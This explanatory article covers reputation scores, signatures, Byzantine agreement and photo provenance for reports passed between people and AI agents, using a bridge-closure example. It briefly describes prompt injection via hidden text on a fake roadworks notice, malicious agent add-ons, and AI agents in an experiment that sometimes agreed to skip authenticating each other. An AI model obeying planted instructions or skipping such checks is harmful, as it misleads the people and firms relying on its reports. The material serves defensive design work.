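# Reputation and Layered Checks for Information Passed Between People and AI Agents

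## What it means to vouch for information in a network

Reputation and layered checks are two ways of deciding whether to act on second-hand information. A reputation is a record of how a participant has behaved, which others use to guess how it will behave next. Layered checks test the information itself, starting with quick checks and moving to more thorough ones where doubt remains. Buyers on online marketplaces rely on reputation and newspaper readers rely on layered checks, usually without thinking about it. Both methods matter more now that AI systems send, pass on and check information on people's behalf, often with nobody reading it on the way.

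Suppose a woman out walking finds barriers across a road bridge and tells the AI assistant on her phone. The assistant summarises her report and sends it to the AI agent of a haulage firm whose lorries use that road. The firm's agent alerts a human dispatcher, who radios three drivers and tells them to use the next crossing. Nobody at the firm has seen the bridge or met the witness. She may have mistaken a lane closure for a full one, or the assistant may have named the wrong bridge. A rival haulier may also have invented the report to delay the lorries.

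The report crosses three kinds of link. The dispatcher's radio call runs from person to person, and it is the easy case because the drivers know the voice, can ask questions, and will remember if the detour was for nothing. The witness talking to her assistant, and the firm's agent writing to the dispatcher, are links between a person and a machine. The link between the assistant and the firm's agent is machine to machine, with no familiar voice and no one who would be embarrassed by a false report. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper on how people and AI systems hand tasks to one another, note that research has mostly dealt with people instructing machines, and they expect dealings between machines to become far more common. They also note that AI models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong, and that people who have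 come to trust an automated system can abandon it quickly after one surprising error. A dispatcher reading the agent's message can therefore trust it too much, or trust it too little after a recent mistake.

### Trust, reputation and vouching

An agent is any person, or any AI system acting for someone, that sends, relays or checks information. The recipient is the agent that has to decide whether to act. In the bridge case, the dispatcher is the recipient, although the assistant and the firm's agent each faced a similar decision a moment earlier.

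Trust is one recipient's belief that a given agent will be right, or honest, about a given matter. *Survey on social reputation mechanisms* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2022) represents it as an arrow from agent i to agent j, labeled with the value v that i assigns to j. This value doesn't show how much j trusts i. But a single number also leaves out which matter the trust applies to. For example, the dispatcher may trust the firm's agent on road closures and ignore it on the weather.

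Reputation is the shared record of an agent's past conduct, or a score computed from it. Tomašev and colleagues similarly describe reputation as public and verifiable, and distinguish it from trust, which is private and depends on context. An agent with an excellent reputation can therefore still fall short of what a particular recipient requires for a risky job.

To relay is to pass on information received from another agent, and each transfer is one hop. The witness's report makes two hops to reach the dispatcher and a third to reach the drivers. To vouch is to stake one's own reputation on another agent or on a claim. Relaying and vouching are easy to confuse because the messages can look almost alike. If the assistant writes "a user reports the bridge closed", it has relayed the report, and its message is accurate even if the bridge is open. If it writes "the bridge is closed", it has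 vouched for the claim, and the error should count against it if the bridge is open. A relayed report can become a vouched claim when an agent along the chain leaves out "a user reports", even though no one has learned anything new.

A verifier is a person, program or AI model that checks a claim or a piece of work, such as a program that looks at the bridge's traffic camera to see whether the bridge is closed. If the firm's agent only reads the message, however carefully, it has not verified the closure.

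### Three questions about one report

The dispatcher needs to know who made a claim, whether that agent is usually right, and whether the claim is true. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A message can be correctly attributed to someone who is often mistaken. An agent that is nearly always right can still be wrong in a particular case, and a stranger can be telling the truth.

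Intelligence services grade the source and the claim separately. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures*, an evaluator gives the source a letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable) and the information a number from 1 (completely credible) to 5 (improbable). The evaluator uses F or 6 when reliability or credibility cannot be judged. A probably true report from a usually reliable source is graded B2. Evaluators are supposed to set each grade without letting the other influence it. They should also consider whether the source had access to what it reported.

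On this scale the unknown witness is an F rather than an E, because nobody has caught her being wrong. If a traffic camera shows the barriers, her report might become F1. If the firm's agent, which has been right for years, reported a closure while the camera showed lorries driving across, its report would be closer to A5. Access matters here too, because only the witness was at the bridge. The assistant and the firm's agent may deserve an A for passing messages on faithfully, but neither could see whether there were barriers.

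People find it hard to keep the two grades separate. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), who tested the scales on 74 intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts, note that people assigning the grades most often match them, pairing A with 1, B with 2 and so on. In 1975, Samet had US Army captains interpret the same grades in two different tasks, and about a third of the comparisons were ambiguous or plainly inconsistent. Some matching is reasonable, since reliable sources provide more true reports. But if the source's reliability has already improved the number, a reader who weighs the letter and number together counts the same evidence twice.

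### How likely is the claim?

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how the source's reliability and the claim's plausibility combine. Suppose the bridge is closed on one morning in ten, so that before any message arrives the dispatcher puts the chance of a closure at 10%. That starting figure is the prior. Suppose also that the source is right 90% of the time, whether the bridge is open or closed. Over 1,000 mornings the bridge is closed on 100, and the source correctly reports 90 of those. It is open on the other 900, and the source wrongly reports a closure on 90. That makes 180 reports of a closure, of which 90 are true:

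P(closed | report) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

So when a source that is right nine times in ten reports a closure, the report is as likely to be false as true. Closures are rare enough that the source wrongly reports them on open mornings as often as it correctly reports them on closed ones.

A source can be right 90% of the time and still give worthless reports. A program that reports the bridge open every morning, without looking, is right on 900 mornings out of 1,000, the same 90% record as the source above. The value of a closure report depends on how much more often the source reports a closure when there is one than when there is none. For the source above, those rates are 90% and 10%, a ratio of nine to one. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by this ratio gives odds of 9 to 9, the same even chance as before.

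An even chance of a closure may be more than enough to justify rerouting. If the detour adds 20 minutes to each lorry's trip and meeting the barriers adds an hour, rerouting saves time on average whenever the chance of a closure is above one in three. A dispatcher would want a much higher chance before cancelling the day's deliveries. The stakes should affect how likely a closure must be before the dispatcher acts, but not the dispatcher's estimate of how likely it is.

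A second witness of the same quality, who saw the bridge independently, multiplies the odds by nine again and raises the chance of a closure to 90%. A third raises it to almost 99%. But a second message that only repeats the first witness adds no evidence, and the dispatcher may be unable to tell it from an independent report. NATO warns of this problem, which it calls circular reporting. It can arise when many intermediaries retransmit a report from a single source.

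### Why AI agents change the problem

This arithmetic applies with or without AI. Chris Riley heads the Data Transfer Initiative, which works on moving personal data safely between services. In *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI*, Riley (2026) argues that the clear change is how quickly and easily people build and adopt software, and that they still have the old responsibilities of knowing who made the software and that the user authorised it. This is a fair account of personal data, Riley's subject, but it understates the change for reports about the world.

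AI agents are easy to create. A rival haulier might set up ten AI assistants with ten names in minutes, instead of having to recruit ten human witnesses. Werthenbach and Pouwelse describe how an attacker can raise its own reputation by instantly creating Sybil identities, which are many identities secretly run by one party.

AI agents are also fast. The firm's agent can take in many reports while the dispatcher is still reading the first, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who have to check long records of machine reasoning become a bottleneck. People may then be tempted to let messages through. Tomašev and colleagues argue that each agent in a long chain may become an "unthinking router" that complies with any request that doesn't break an explicit rule, and that a small misunderstanding at the start can quickly travel to the end.

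Many AI agents are also copies of one another, and two agents built on the same model are more likely than two people to misread a sign in the same way. If three such assistants mistake one blurred photograph of a lane closure for a full closure, the dispatcher receives three reports but has no more evidence than one report would provide. Tomašev and colleagues make the same point about delegated tasks, where agents that are too similar fail together.

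Another risk is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page, document or message, and an AI model that reads the text follows them as though its user had given them. Small print on a fake roadworks notice, for example, could lead the assistant to report a false closure. This attack gets past the first two of the dispatcher's questions, because the message really does come from the assistant, with a valid signature (a cryptographic proof of who sent it), and the assistant's record is excellent. Attackers can also use malicious add-ons. Riley cites researchers who found that 12% to 20% of the add-ons in repositories for OpenClaw, a widely used AI assistant, and for similar agents were intentionally harmful.

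### Who is working on it

*Scaling Trust*, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has nearly £50 million to help AI agents coordinate securely on people's behalf. Its thesis, also titled *Scaling Trust* (2026), treats this as a separate problem from making agents more capable or more faithful to their users, and rests on the bet that progress is possible even while agents are poor at both. The money funds open-source tools, fundamental research that includes provable defences against prompt injection, and a competition called the Arena.

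The Arena planned under ARIA's *Scaling Trust* is a physical site in the UK, due to go live in early 2027. AI agents there will run organisations in a small economy and sell real products, while opposing teams earn rewards for demonstrating weaknesses. In one challenge that ARIA is considering, which resembles the bridge example, competing robot teams would map a disaster site together while some of the agents share false information. ARIA also asks in the thesis how an agent can establish that a sensor reading is authentic. A signature can prove which camera sent a picture of barriers, but not that the scene wasn't staged.

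ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the first teams, including a University of Cambridge group working on watermarks in robots' movements. The theory grants cover models that learn to produce checkable proofs along with their answers. Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes an earlier ARIA-funded project on negotiating and enforcing contracts between language-model agents that do not trust each other.

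The law firm Pillsbury reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is exploring how software and AI agents should prove their identity and receive permissions. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, NIST also asked for views on auditing agents and limiting prompt injection. Much of the work in both countries concerns tasks, permissions and contracts. A factual report, such as one about a bridge, needs the same controls and also some observation of the thing it describes.

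### The working parts

For the dispatcher to rely on a stranger's report, the network needs an identity for each agent, a record, a chain, a check and a penalty, roughly in that order. Identity comes first because the firm must be able to tell that today's message comes from the same agent as last month's. This doesn't always require a legal name. With a stable identity, the firm can keep a record of what the agent has reported and how it turned out.

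The dispatcher has no record of the witness, but the firm's agent may have one of her assistant. Agents along the chain can vouch for one another and attach the report's provenance, the record of where it came from and who handled it. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an intermediary send an attestation, a signed statement of what it saw or checked. The firm's agent then does not need to watch the witness directly, but it must judge how well the assistant can assess her.

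A chain can carry false claims as easily as true ones, so at some point a verifier has to look at the camera or call the road authority. Checking takes time and money, and many reports will get only a minimal check or none. The results must also go into the record so that others can learn which agents were right. An agent that vouched for a false closure then loses standing or a bond, which is money it deposited in advance in case its claim proved false. Losing standing is a penalty only if the agent cannot return under a new name, so this penalty again depends on establishing identity.

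## Identities and signatures: knowing who said what

Anyone, including the rival haulier, can put the assistant's name on a message. If the firm's agent relied on names alone, a stranger could use the assistant's good record to make a false report seem credible and leave the assistant with the blame. A digital signature prevents this by tying each message to a secret that only the sender holds.

### How a signature works

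The assistant's software generates a key pair, two mathematically linked numbers, before it sends anything. It keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. To sign a report, the software computes a hash, a short number calculated from the text that changes completely if even one letter changes. It then combines the hash with the private key to produce a signature, which it sends with the report. The firm's agent computes the hash of the report it received and uses the public key to check that the signature matches.

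Small numbers are enough to show how RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, does this. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the report's hash is 4. The assistant raises the hash to the power of the private key and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. The firm's agent raises the result to the power of 3 and does the same:

Signing: 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16. The signature is 16.

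Checking: 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4. This matches the hash.

If someone along the way changes the report so that its hash becomes 5, the signature still gives 4 and the check fails. The number 33 is so small that an attacker can easily factor it into 3 × 11 and use those factors to find the private key, 7. Real RSA keys typically use a number more than 600 digits long, and the scheme is safe only while nobody can factor that number.

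An attacker who can't forge a report may still resend an old one. A genuine report of a closure in March would pass the same check in June. Senders therefore include the time and a number they never reuse, and recipients reject anything stale or repeated.

If a thief copies the assistant's private key, anything the thief signs will pass as the assistant's. The owner then has to revoke the key by publishing a notice that recipients should no longer accept it, which works only if recipients check for the notice. Even then, they may not know whether a report dated before the theft is genuine, because the thief can put last week's date on a report signed today. A timestamp signed by an independent service helps by showing which reports existed before the theft.

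A valid signature proves that a particular key signed particular bytes. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026), a proposal for identifying AI agents online, separates evidence, which anyone can check without trusting whoever produced it, from attestation, which is somebody's claim. The assistant's signed report is evidence that its key signed the words "the bridge is closed", but only an attestation that the bridge is closed. The signature doesn't rule out that someone fooled the assistant. On NATO's scale, the dispatcher can use the signature to find the sender's letter grade, but it has no bearing on the number.

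### Three generals and one traitor

Signatures matter most when some of the agents passing a message along are dishonest. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease worked out how much difference signatures make. In their puzzle, a commander sends an order to his lieutenants, who can also send messages to one another. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors and may say anything. The loyal lieutenants must all obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be his. The generals stand for computers that must act on the same reading when some of them are faulty, but they could equally be dispatchers who must send a convoy by one route.

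Suppose three generals send unsigned messages and one of them is a traitor. The loyal commander tells both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2, the traitor, tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has to attack because his loyal commander ordered it.

Suppose instead that the commander is the traitor. He tells Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 honestly reports his order to Lieutenant 1. Lieutenant 1 has now received the same two messages as before, so he can't tell the cases apart and has to attack again. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to follow the order he received directly and retreat. The two loyal lieutenants do opposite things, and no cleverer rule can prevent this.

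With a fourth general, the loyal generals can agree despite one traitor. If the commander is loyal and one of his three lieutenants is not, each loyal lieutenant hears the true order from both the commander and the other loyal lieutenant, and those two messages outvote the traitor's. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal. They exchange whatever he told them, so they all have the same three messages and reach the same majority.

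Coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals, so ten traitors require a group of 31. To see why, suppose a procedure let 3m generals cope with m traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of m generals. A single traitor among the three would control only m parts, which the procedure can handle, so three generals could cope with one traitor. The example has just ruled that out. Lamport and colleagues show that the limit holds even if the loyal generals only need to attack within ten minutes of one another. The number of messages their procedure needs also grows quickly, from 9 for four generals with one traitor to 156 for seven generals with two.

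If nobody can forge signatures, three generals can agree on a plan even when one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor. Lieutenant 2 can't forge the commander's signature on an order to retreat, so Lieutenant 1 sees only the signed order to attack and follows it. Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and he signs an order to attack for one lieutenant and an order to retreat for the other. The lieutenants forward these to each other, so both have both orders. Any rule they agreed on in advance, such as retreating whenever orders conflict, makes them do the same thing.

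They also know that the commander is the traitor, since only he could have signed both orders. Anyone can check the signatures, so they can prove it to people who weren't there. This is useful for keeping a record of agents' conduct, because if an agent tells two recipients different things and signs both messages, the recipients can use those messages to prove it.

The signed procedure extends to any number of traitors in a group of any size. To handle up to m traitors, each lieutenant who receives an order new to him adds his signature and sends it on, until the order carries the signatures of the commander and m lieutenants. If the commander is a traitor, at most m − 1 lieutenants are, so at least one of the m lieutenants who signed is loyal and has already sent the order to everybody else. The traitors therefore can't give an order to one lieutenant at the last moment and keep it from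 the others.

This result depends on messages getting through. A dishonest relay that can't alter the witness's report can still discard it, and if every route to the dispatcher runs through dishonest relays, no procedure can guarantee that the report arrives. Agreement also doesn't make a report true, since two dispatchers could agree on a closure that the witness invented. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor may supply a meaningless reading, and that their procedures can only make every computer use the same one. They recommend several separate sensors for important readings.

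### Tying a key to its owner

A public key is only a number, and the dispatcher needs to know whose it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by an issuer, that a public key belongs to a particular holder. The issuer might check the company register for a firm, or a passport for a person. The recipient has to trust the issuer. Issuers sometimes make mistakes, and public logs help to expose the ones in web certificates.

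It is harder to say what an identity belongs to when it is an AI agent's. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and products, distinguishes the trained model, the agent built by giving that model instructions and tools, and the program running at a given moment. Thousands of agents can use the same model, and a single agent can run as thousands of copies.

The most mature technology identifies the running program. A widely used implementation of SPIFFE, an open standard for doing this, checks which program is requesting a certificate, and from which account and machine, before issuing a short-lived one. Another program on the same computer therefore can't get the assistant's certificate just by requesting it. Otsuka and colleagues object that such methods authenticate the container but don't examine its contents. An assistant fooled by the fake roadworks notice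 still holds a valid certificate.

One proposal puts a hash of the model's parameters and its software version into the agent's identity document, so that changing the model invalidates the identity. This would stop an operator from secretly swapping in a cheaper model while keeping the reputation a better one had earned. It wouldn't help with the fake notice, which changes what the model reads but not its parameters.

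### Acting on someone's behalf

The firm's agent also needs to identify whom the assistant represents. Many people give their AI agents their own passwords. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, warns that a service may then be unable to tell the agent from its user. If the assistant used the witness's password and garbled a report, the record would show that the witness had sent it.

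A delegation credential distinguishes the user from the assistant. Under an extension of OAuth, the standard that lets an app use someone's account without their password, the assistant presents its own credential together with one from the user and receives a new credential that names each in a separate field. The new credential can also limit what the assistant may do, such as letting it report road conditions but not book repairs. If the assistant hands part of the job to another agent, the permissions should only shrink. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service along such a chain trace it back to the original person. Services also lack a common vocabulary for comparing permissions, so software often can't determine whether a step has widened them.

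Even a complete chain would show only that the witness had authorised the assistant, which might still misreport what she said. She could guard against this by having her phone sign her own words, which the firm's agent could compare with the assistant's summary. Google's Agent Payments Protocol protects purchases in a similar way, according to *Provable Authority* (2026), a paper proposing a way to check who may approve a transaction. The buyer's signed authorisation includes a hash of the transaction, so an agent can't reuse it for a different one.

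Asking the user to approve each step is another safeguard. An agent can send its request to an identity provider, which shows a prompt on the user's phone and issues the credential only after the user accepts. But NIST warns that people who get too many prompts start to press "allow" without reading. The resulting credential is still genuine, but it shows only that somebody pressed the button.

### One person, one credential

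None of this would stop the rival haulier with ten AI assistants, who can generate ten key pairs in a second. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) proposes a credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing which one. Each issuer gives each person at most one credential, after a check that is partly offline, such as appearing in person or showing a passport. Nobody, including the issuer, can link what the holder does on one service to what they do on another.

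Cryptography can meet both requirements, letting a service recognise a returning holder without identifying anyone. The holder's device computes a pseudonym from the secret inside the credential and the name of the service, so the pseudonym stays the same on every visit to that service but differs from those used on other services. The device then uses a zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates that a statement is true without revealing anything else, to show that the pseudonym came from a valid credential.

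A road-report service could use this to accept one account per credential. The haulier with ten assistants could then register only one, or three if the service recognised three issuers. Adler and colleagues accept this looser limit because a single issuer would have too much power. They also suggest that people use the credential to back their AI agents. A service could then suspend the person behind an agent that kept sending false reports, and that person couldn't return under a new name with the same credential. A firm suing over a false report would still need another way to find out who was responsible.

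Holders can sell or lend their credentials. Where services don't limit the number of accounts, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", in which people pass the check and then hand the account to a bot. Expiry dates and repeated checks make this harder, but they also make the credential less convenient for honest users. Some people would struggle to get one at all, since about 850 million have no official identity document. Adler and colleagues argue for building such systems, though they cite British Columbia's Person Credential as a relevant existing one.

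### What is in use and what is on paper

By late 2026, a company could use existing tools to give its own AI agents sound identities. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block runs SPIFFE together with OAuth in production. Most organisations were well behind. In one survey they cite, 22% treated AI agents as having their own identities, and 46% let agents use shared access keys. When several agents share a key, nobody can keep a separate record for each.

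The main candidates for use between organisations are two industry protocols, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which connects agents to one another. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey from November, finds that they standardise how the two ends of a connection authenticate and set broad permissions, but not the finer control of individual operations. Under A2A, an agent publishes a card listing its name, its skills and how to connect to it. The publisher can sign the card, but no outsider checks what is on it, so the rival haulier could publish a properly signed card for a "County Road Watch" that doesn't exist.

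People may also not use the protections a protocol offers. Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 MCP servers in April 2026 and found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks, no message signing and no protection against resent messages. Sharif is promoting a remedy and so has a reason to stress the gap, but there is little room to exaggerate it when the figure is this high.

Besides Google's protocol, *Provable Authority* lists one from OpenAI and Stripe for checkout by AI agents and one from Visa that authenticates agents to merchants. Software platforms increasingly issue agent identifiers, each in its own format, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026). An agent with a long record on one platform may therefore look new on another. Blockchain registries such as ERC-8004 aim to make agents easier to find across platforms.

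Other schemes are still only proposals. Anyone can submit an internet draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, and a draft lapses after six months unless its author renews it. Sharif's draft was due to lapse on 6 October 2026. A more ambitious draft, called AIMS, combines SPIFFE, OAuth and other standards into one design for AI agents. Its security considerations section still read "TODO Security" when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April.

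The US effort is further along, but it has not produced a standard either. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's plan for a demonstration project. It drew more than 600 responses, and on 27 October NIST published ten design principles (Biometric Update, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*). Under these principles, each agent has its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access is temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten, and it has yet to publish its practical guide. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the project, as first planned, leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. The haulage firm is dealing with such an agent, a stranger's assistant with a report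 about a bridge.

Good credentials can still fail if a language model decides whether to ask for them. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, describes an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which AI agents could authenticate each other but occasionally agreed not to. The haulage firm would do better to put the check in ordinary software that rejects unsigned messages before its agent reads them.

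### A camera as the witness

The witness could also support part of her report with a photograph of the barriers, signed by the camera that took it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a standard for this. A camera that follows the standard holds a private key and signs each picture when it is taken, along with details such as the time and the camera settings. Editing software can add signed entries about later changes. A certificate ties the key to the camera, and Nikon's manual tells owners to delete the certificate before they pass the camera on, so that the next owner can't sign under the old identity.

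The signed details are only as accurate as the information the camera records. Canon, which began offering a C2PA system to news organisations in May 2026, warns that the capture time comes from the camera's clock and may be wrong. Its system adds timestamps from independent services, but a photograph of last year's roadworks could still receive today's timestamp.

A camera can take a genuine photograph of a fake picture on a screen. Sony's Camera Verify, which opened to individual photographers on 2 December 2026, uses depth measurements to check that the camera was pointing at a solid object, as Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service* explains. This check would expose a photograph of a screen but not a staged scene, and Mynavi News' *ソニー、写真が実際にカメラで撮影されたことを証明する「Camera Verify」。個人でも利用可能に* (2026) notes that the service doesn't guarantee that what a picture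 shows is true.

Few witnesses will have one of the ten Sony cameras that the service supports, or pay for a subscription. Google's current Pixel phones add C2PA data to every photo from the camera app by default, according to Digitec's *Sony launches authenticity proof for photos*, so they are a more likely source of signed pictures from passers-by. Still, the dispatcher should give little weight to a missing signature. Most genuine photographs never had one. The chain of proof also breaks if somebody strips out the data or edits the file in other software, according to DOCMA's *Canon führt Authentizitätssystem für Pressefotografen ein*.

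Nikon's experience shows how a signing camera can fail. On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) announced new Z6III camera software that included C2PA signing. Within days Adam Horshack, a photographer who owned a Z6III, found a flaw in its multiple exposure mode, which merges several pictures into one. The camera would merge in an unsigned picture and sign the result. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported that Nikon suspended the service on 5 September.

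Horshack first obtained a valid signature for a picture from a camera that had no certificate. He later got his Z6III to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The signed image was an exact digital copy of the AI's output rather than a photo of it on a screen. The cryptography worked correctly, since the camera's key had signed those bytes. The mistake was letting a picture from elsewhere reach the signing step.

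Later in September, Nikon told users that it was revoking every certificate it had issued for the service. This also hurt honest photographers, whose genuine pictures from those days no longer counted as proven. The suspension had not stopped the forgeries, because a camera that already held a certificate could keep signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's online service, which would remove the certificate.

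The revocation also had less effect than Nikon intended, because the available checking tools didn't look for revoked certificates unless the user changed a setting. When Horshack forced the check, his fakes failed it. heise online's *Photo news* reported that other checking sites were still accepting the fakes. Nikon had no control over those tools, so Horshack asked the developers of one, c2patool, to turn the check on by default.

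## Turning a track record into a score

Once signatures tie the assistant's reports to a single key, the haulage firm can record how each report turned out. After a few dozen reports, the assistant has a track record, but a dispatcher with three lorries approaching a bridge has no time to read it. A score reduces the record to a number that the firm's agent can compare with a threshold. The score depends on who supplies the ratings, what they rate, and how the firm combines the ratings and discounts older ones.

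### From one report to one rating

Suppose the assistant reports a closure, and a driver who is already near the bridge finds barriers across it. The firm's agent rates the report 1, but would have rated it 0 if the road had been open. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, also allow values in between, so a report that named the right bridge but mistook a lane closure for a full one could count as half good and half bad. They suggest giving more weight to ratings from valuable transactions, so that many trivial successes can't dominate the score.

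The rating should match what the assistant did. If it only relayed the witness's report, a 0 would blame it for her mistake.

Somebody also has to find out whether a report was true before it can be rated. If the dispatcher believes the report and diverts every lorry, nobody at the firm sees the bridge, and the report may never get a rating. Reports from an agent the firm has stopped listening to may go unrated too. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, demonstrate this with Cairn, a service where AI agents look up a tool, a data source or another agent before using it and leave a rating afterwards. They simulated a group in which some agents always gave wrong answers. When the other agents chose partners at random, the ratings identified the unreliable ones almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.00 (a measure that counts both missed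 cases and false alarms). When the other agents dealt only with those above a fixed score, they stopped getting new evidence about the rest, and F1 fell to 0.07. The firm would do well to keep checking a few reports from agents it has stopped believing.

Systems differ on who may leave a rating. On eBay, only the buyer and seller in a completed auction can rate each other. Cairn accepts ratings from anyone with an access key. Raters are supposed to give their rating full weight if they used the item and half weight if they only inspected it, but they choose the weight themselves, so a dishonest rater can claim experience it doesn't have.

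Ratings of the same thing also have to count towards one score. Two agents may call the same road-data service through web addresses that differ only in a record number, so Cairn strips out such details and combines their ratings.

### The beta score

The obvious score is the share of good ratings, but it treats short records badly. An agent with one report, which happened to be right, would score 100% and outrank an agent that had been right 98 times out of 100. The beta score corrects this by starting every agent with a few imaginary ratings:

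score = (α + good) / (α + β + good + bad)

Here α is the number of imaginary good ratings and β is the number of imaginary bad ones. Jøsang and Ismail set both to 1. A newcomer then scores 1/2, and one good rating raises that score only to 2/3.

The formula comes from Bayes' theorem, which the dispatcher has already used to judge a single report. This time the unknown is the agent's accuracy. With α and β at 1, the firm starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Each good rating then shifts probability toward higher accuracies, and each bad rating shifts it toward lower ones. The resulting spread of probabilities is called a beta distribution, and its average is the score. The score is also the probability that the agent's next report will be good, if the agent's behaviour doesn't change.

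Compare two agents that have both been right 80% of the time:

8 good and 2 bad: (1 + 8) / (2 + 10) = 9/12 = 0.75

80 good and 20 bad: (1 + 80) / (2 + 100) = 81/102 = 0.79

The longer record brings the score closer to 0.8 because the two imaginary ratings matter less among a hundred real ones. Its main benefit is greater certainty, which you can hardly see from the scores. *Explaining Reputation Assessments* (Nunes, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) describes TRAVOS, a later system built on the beta score. TRAVOS measures certainty as the probability that the agent's true accuracy lies within a chosen distance of its score. For a distance of 0.1, that probability is about 58% for the agent with ten ratings and 99% for the agent with a hundred. An agent with 8 good reports and 2 bad ones could easily turn out to be right only 60% of the time.

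Cairn includes this certainty in the score. It divides the number of ratings by that number plus 3 to get a confidence, and pulls the score towards 0.5 when confidence is low. The agent with ten ratings has a confidence of 0.77 and a final score of 0.69, while the agent with a hundred has a confidence of 0.97 and stays at 0.79. Cairn also publishes the confidence beside the score, because otherwise an unrated agent would look the same as one that was wrong half the time.

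The imaginary ratings are an assumption about newcomers, and a network's operators can choose a different one. The operators might set α to 1 and β to 3 if most newcomers turn out to be unreliable. A newcomer would then start at 0.25. The score of the agent with ten ratings would fall from 0.75 to 0.64, but the score of the agent with a hundred would fall only from 0.79 to 0.78.

Ratings from several firms can be combined by adding them up. If one firm has recorded 5 good reports and 1 bad one, and another has recorded 3 good and 1 bad, the total is 8 good and 2 bad, as in the example. Adding works only if the two firms judged separate events and neither copied the other's ratings.

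The firm may also trust its own experience more than other firms' reports. Werthenbach and Pouwelse describe a system called ARRep that gives the firm's own record more weight as it deals with an agent more often. If the firm decides that 20 dealings are enough to judge an agent, then after 5 dealings its own record counts for a quarter of the score and other firms' reports for three quarters. After 20, it ignores the other reports. Jøsang and Ismail discount ratings from raters with poor reputations, so the firm also needs a score for every rater, and eventually a calculation over the whole network.

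### How old ratings fade

An assistant that was accurate last year may since have switched to a cheaper model. To account for such changes, Jøsang and Ismail multiply the weight of all earlier ratings by a fixed number between 0 and 1, which they call the forgetting factor, each time a new rating arrives.

Suppose an agent gets 25 good ratings and then starts sending false reports. If old ratings keep their full weight, its score falls to 0.5 after 25 bad ratings. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the score drops below 0.5 after seven.

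Fading also throws away evidence about agents that haven't changed. At a factor of 0.9, even an endless run of good ratings adds up to at most ten full ones, so the best possible score is 11/12, or about 0.92. At a factor of 0, only the latest rating counts, so no agent can score above 2/3.

Under this scheme, an agent that stops receiving ratings keeps its score indefinitely, because old ratings fade only when a new one arrives. Cairn instead halves the weight of ratings every three days. After three days without a new rating, the agent with 8 good ratings and 2 bad ones would have the equivalent of 4 and 1, and its beta score would fall from 0.75 to 0.71. After a month, its ratings would carry less than a thousandth of their original weight, and its score would be almost exactly 0.5.

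Three days may suit a web service that can break overnight, but it would be too short for the witness's assistant. If she reports one closure a month, the assistant will always look like a newcomer. Bad ratings fade just as quickly, so an agent caught lying can return to a neutral score by keeping quiet for a few weeks.

### Mean and median

The beta score is a kind of average, or mean, and a mean can be easy to manipulate. Suppose nine firms record how far off the assistant's predicted reopening times were, in minutes:

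4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8

The mean and the median (the middle value) are both 6. If the firm that recorded 8 is the rival haulier and it enters 8,000 instead, the mean jumps to 894 minutes, while the median stays at 6. The rival could move the mean to any value it liked by choosing a different false figure.

An attacker needs about half the ratings to control a median, but only one to control a mean when ratings have no upper limit. If the rival controlled four of the nine entries, it could shift the median only within the range of the five honest ones. If it controlled five, it could set the median to any value.

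Most reputation systems limit how far one rater can move a score. If every rating lies between 0 and 1, one dishonest rater among nine can move the mean by at most 0.11. The beta score has the same kind of limit, and its imaginary ratings reduce each rating's effect a little further. In Cairn, a single rating of 0 moves an unrated agent's final score from 0.5 to 0.46.

A median is nearly useless for reports that are either right or wrong, because an agent that is right 51% of the time and one that is right 99% of the time both have a median rating of 1. So it makes sense to use a median for quantities such as delays, and a mean with a cap on each rating for reports that are right or wrong.

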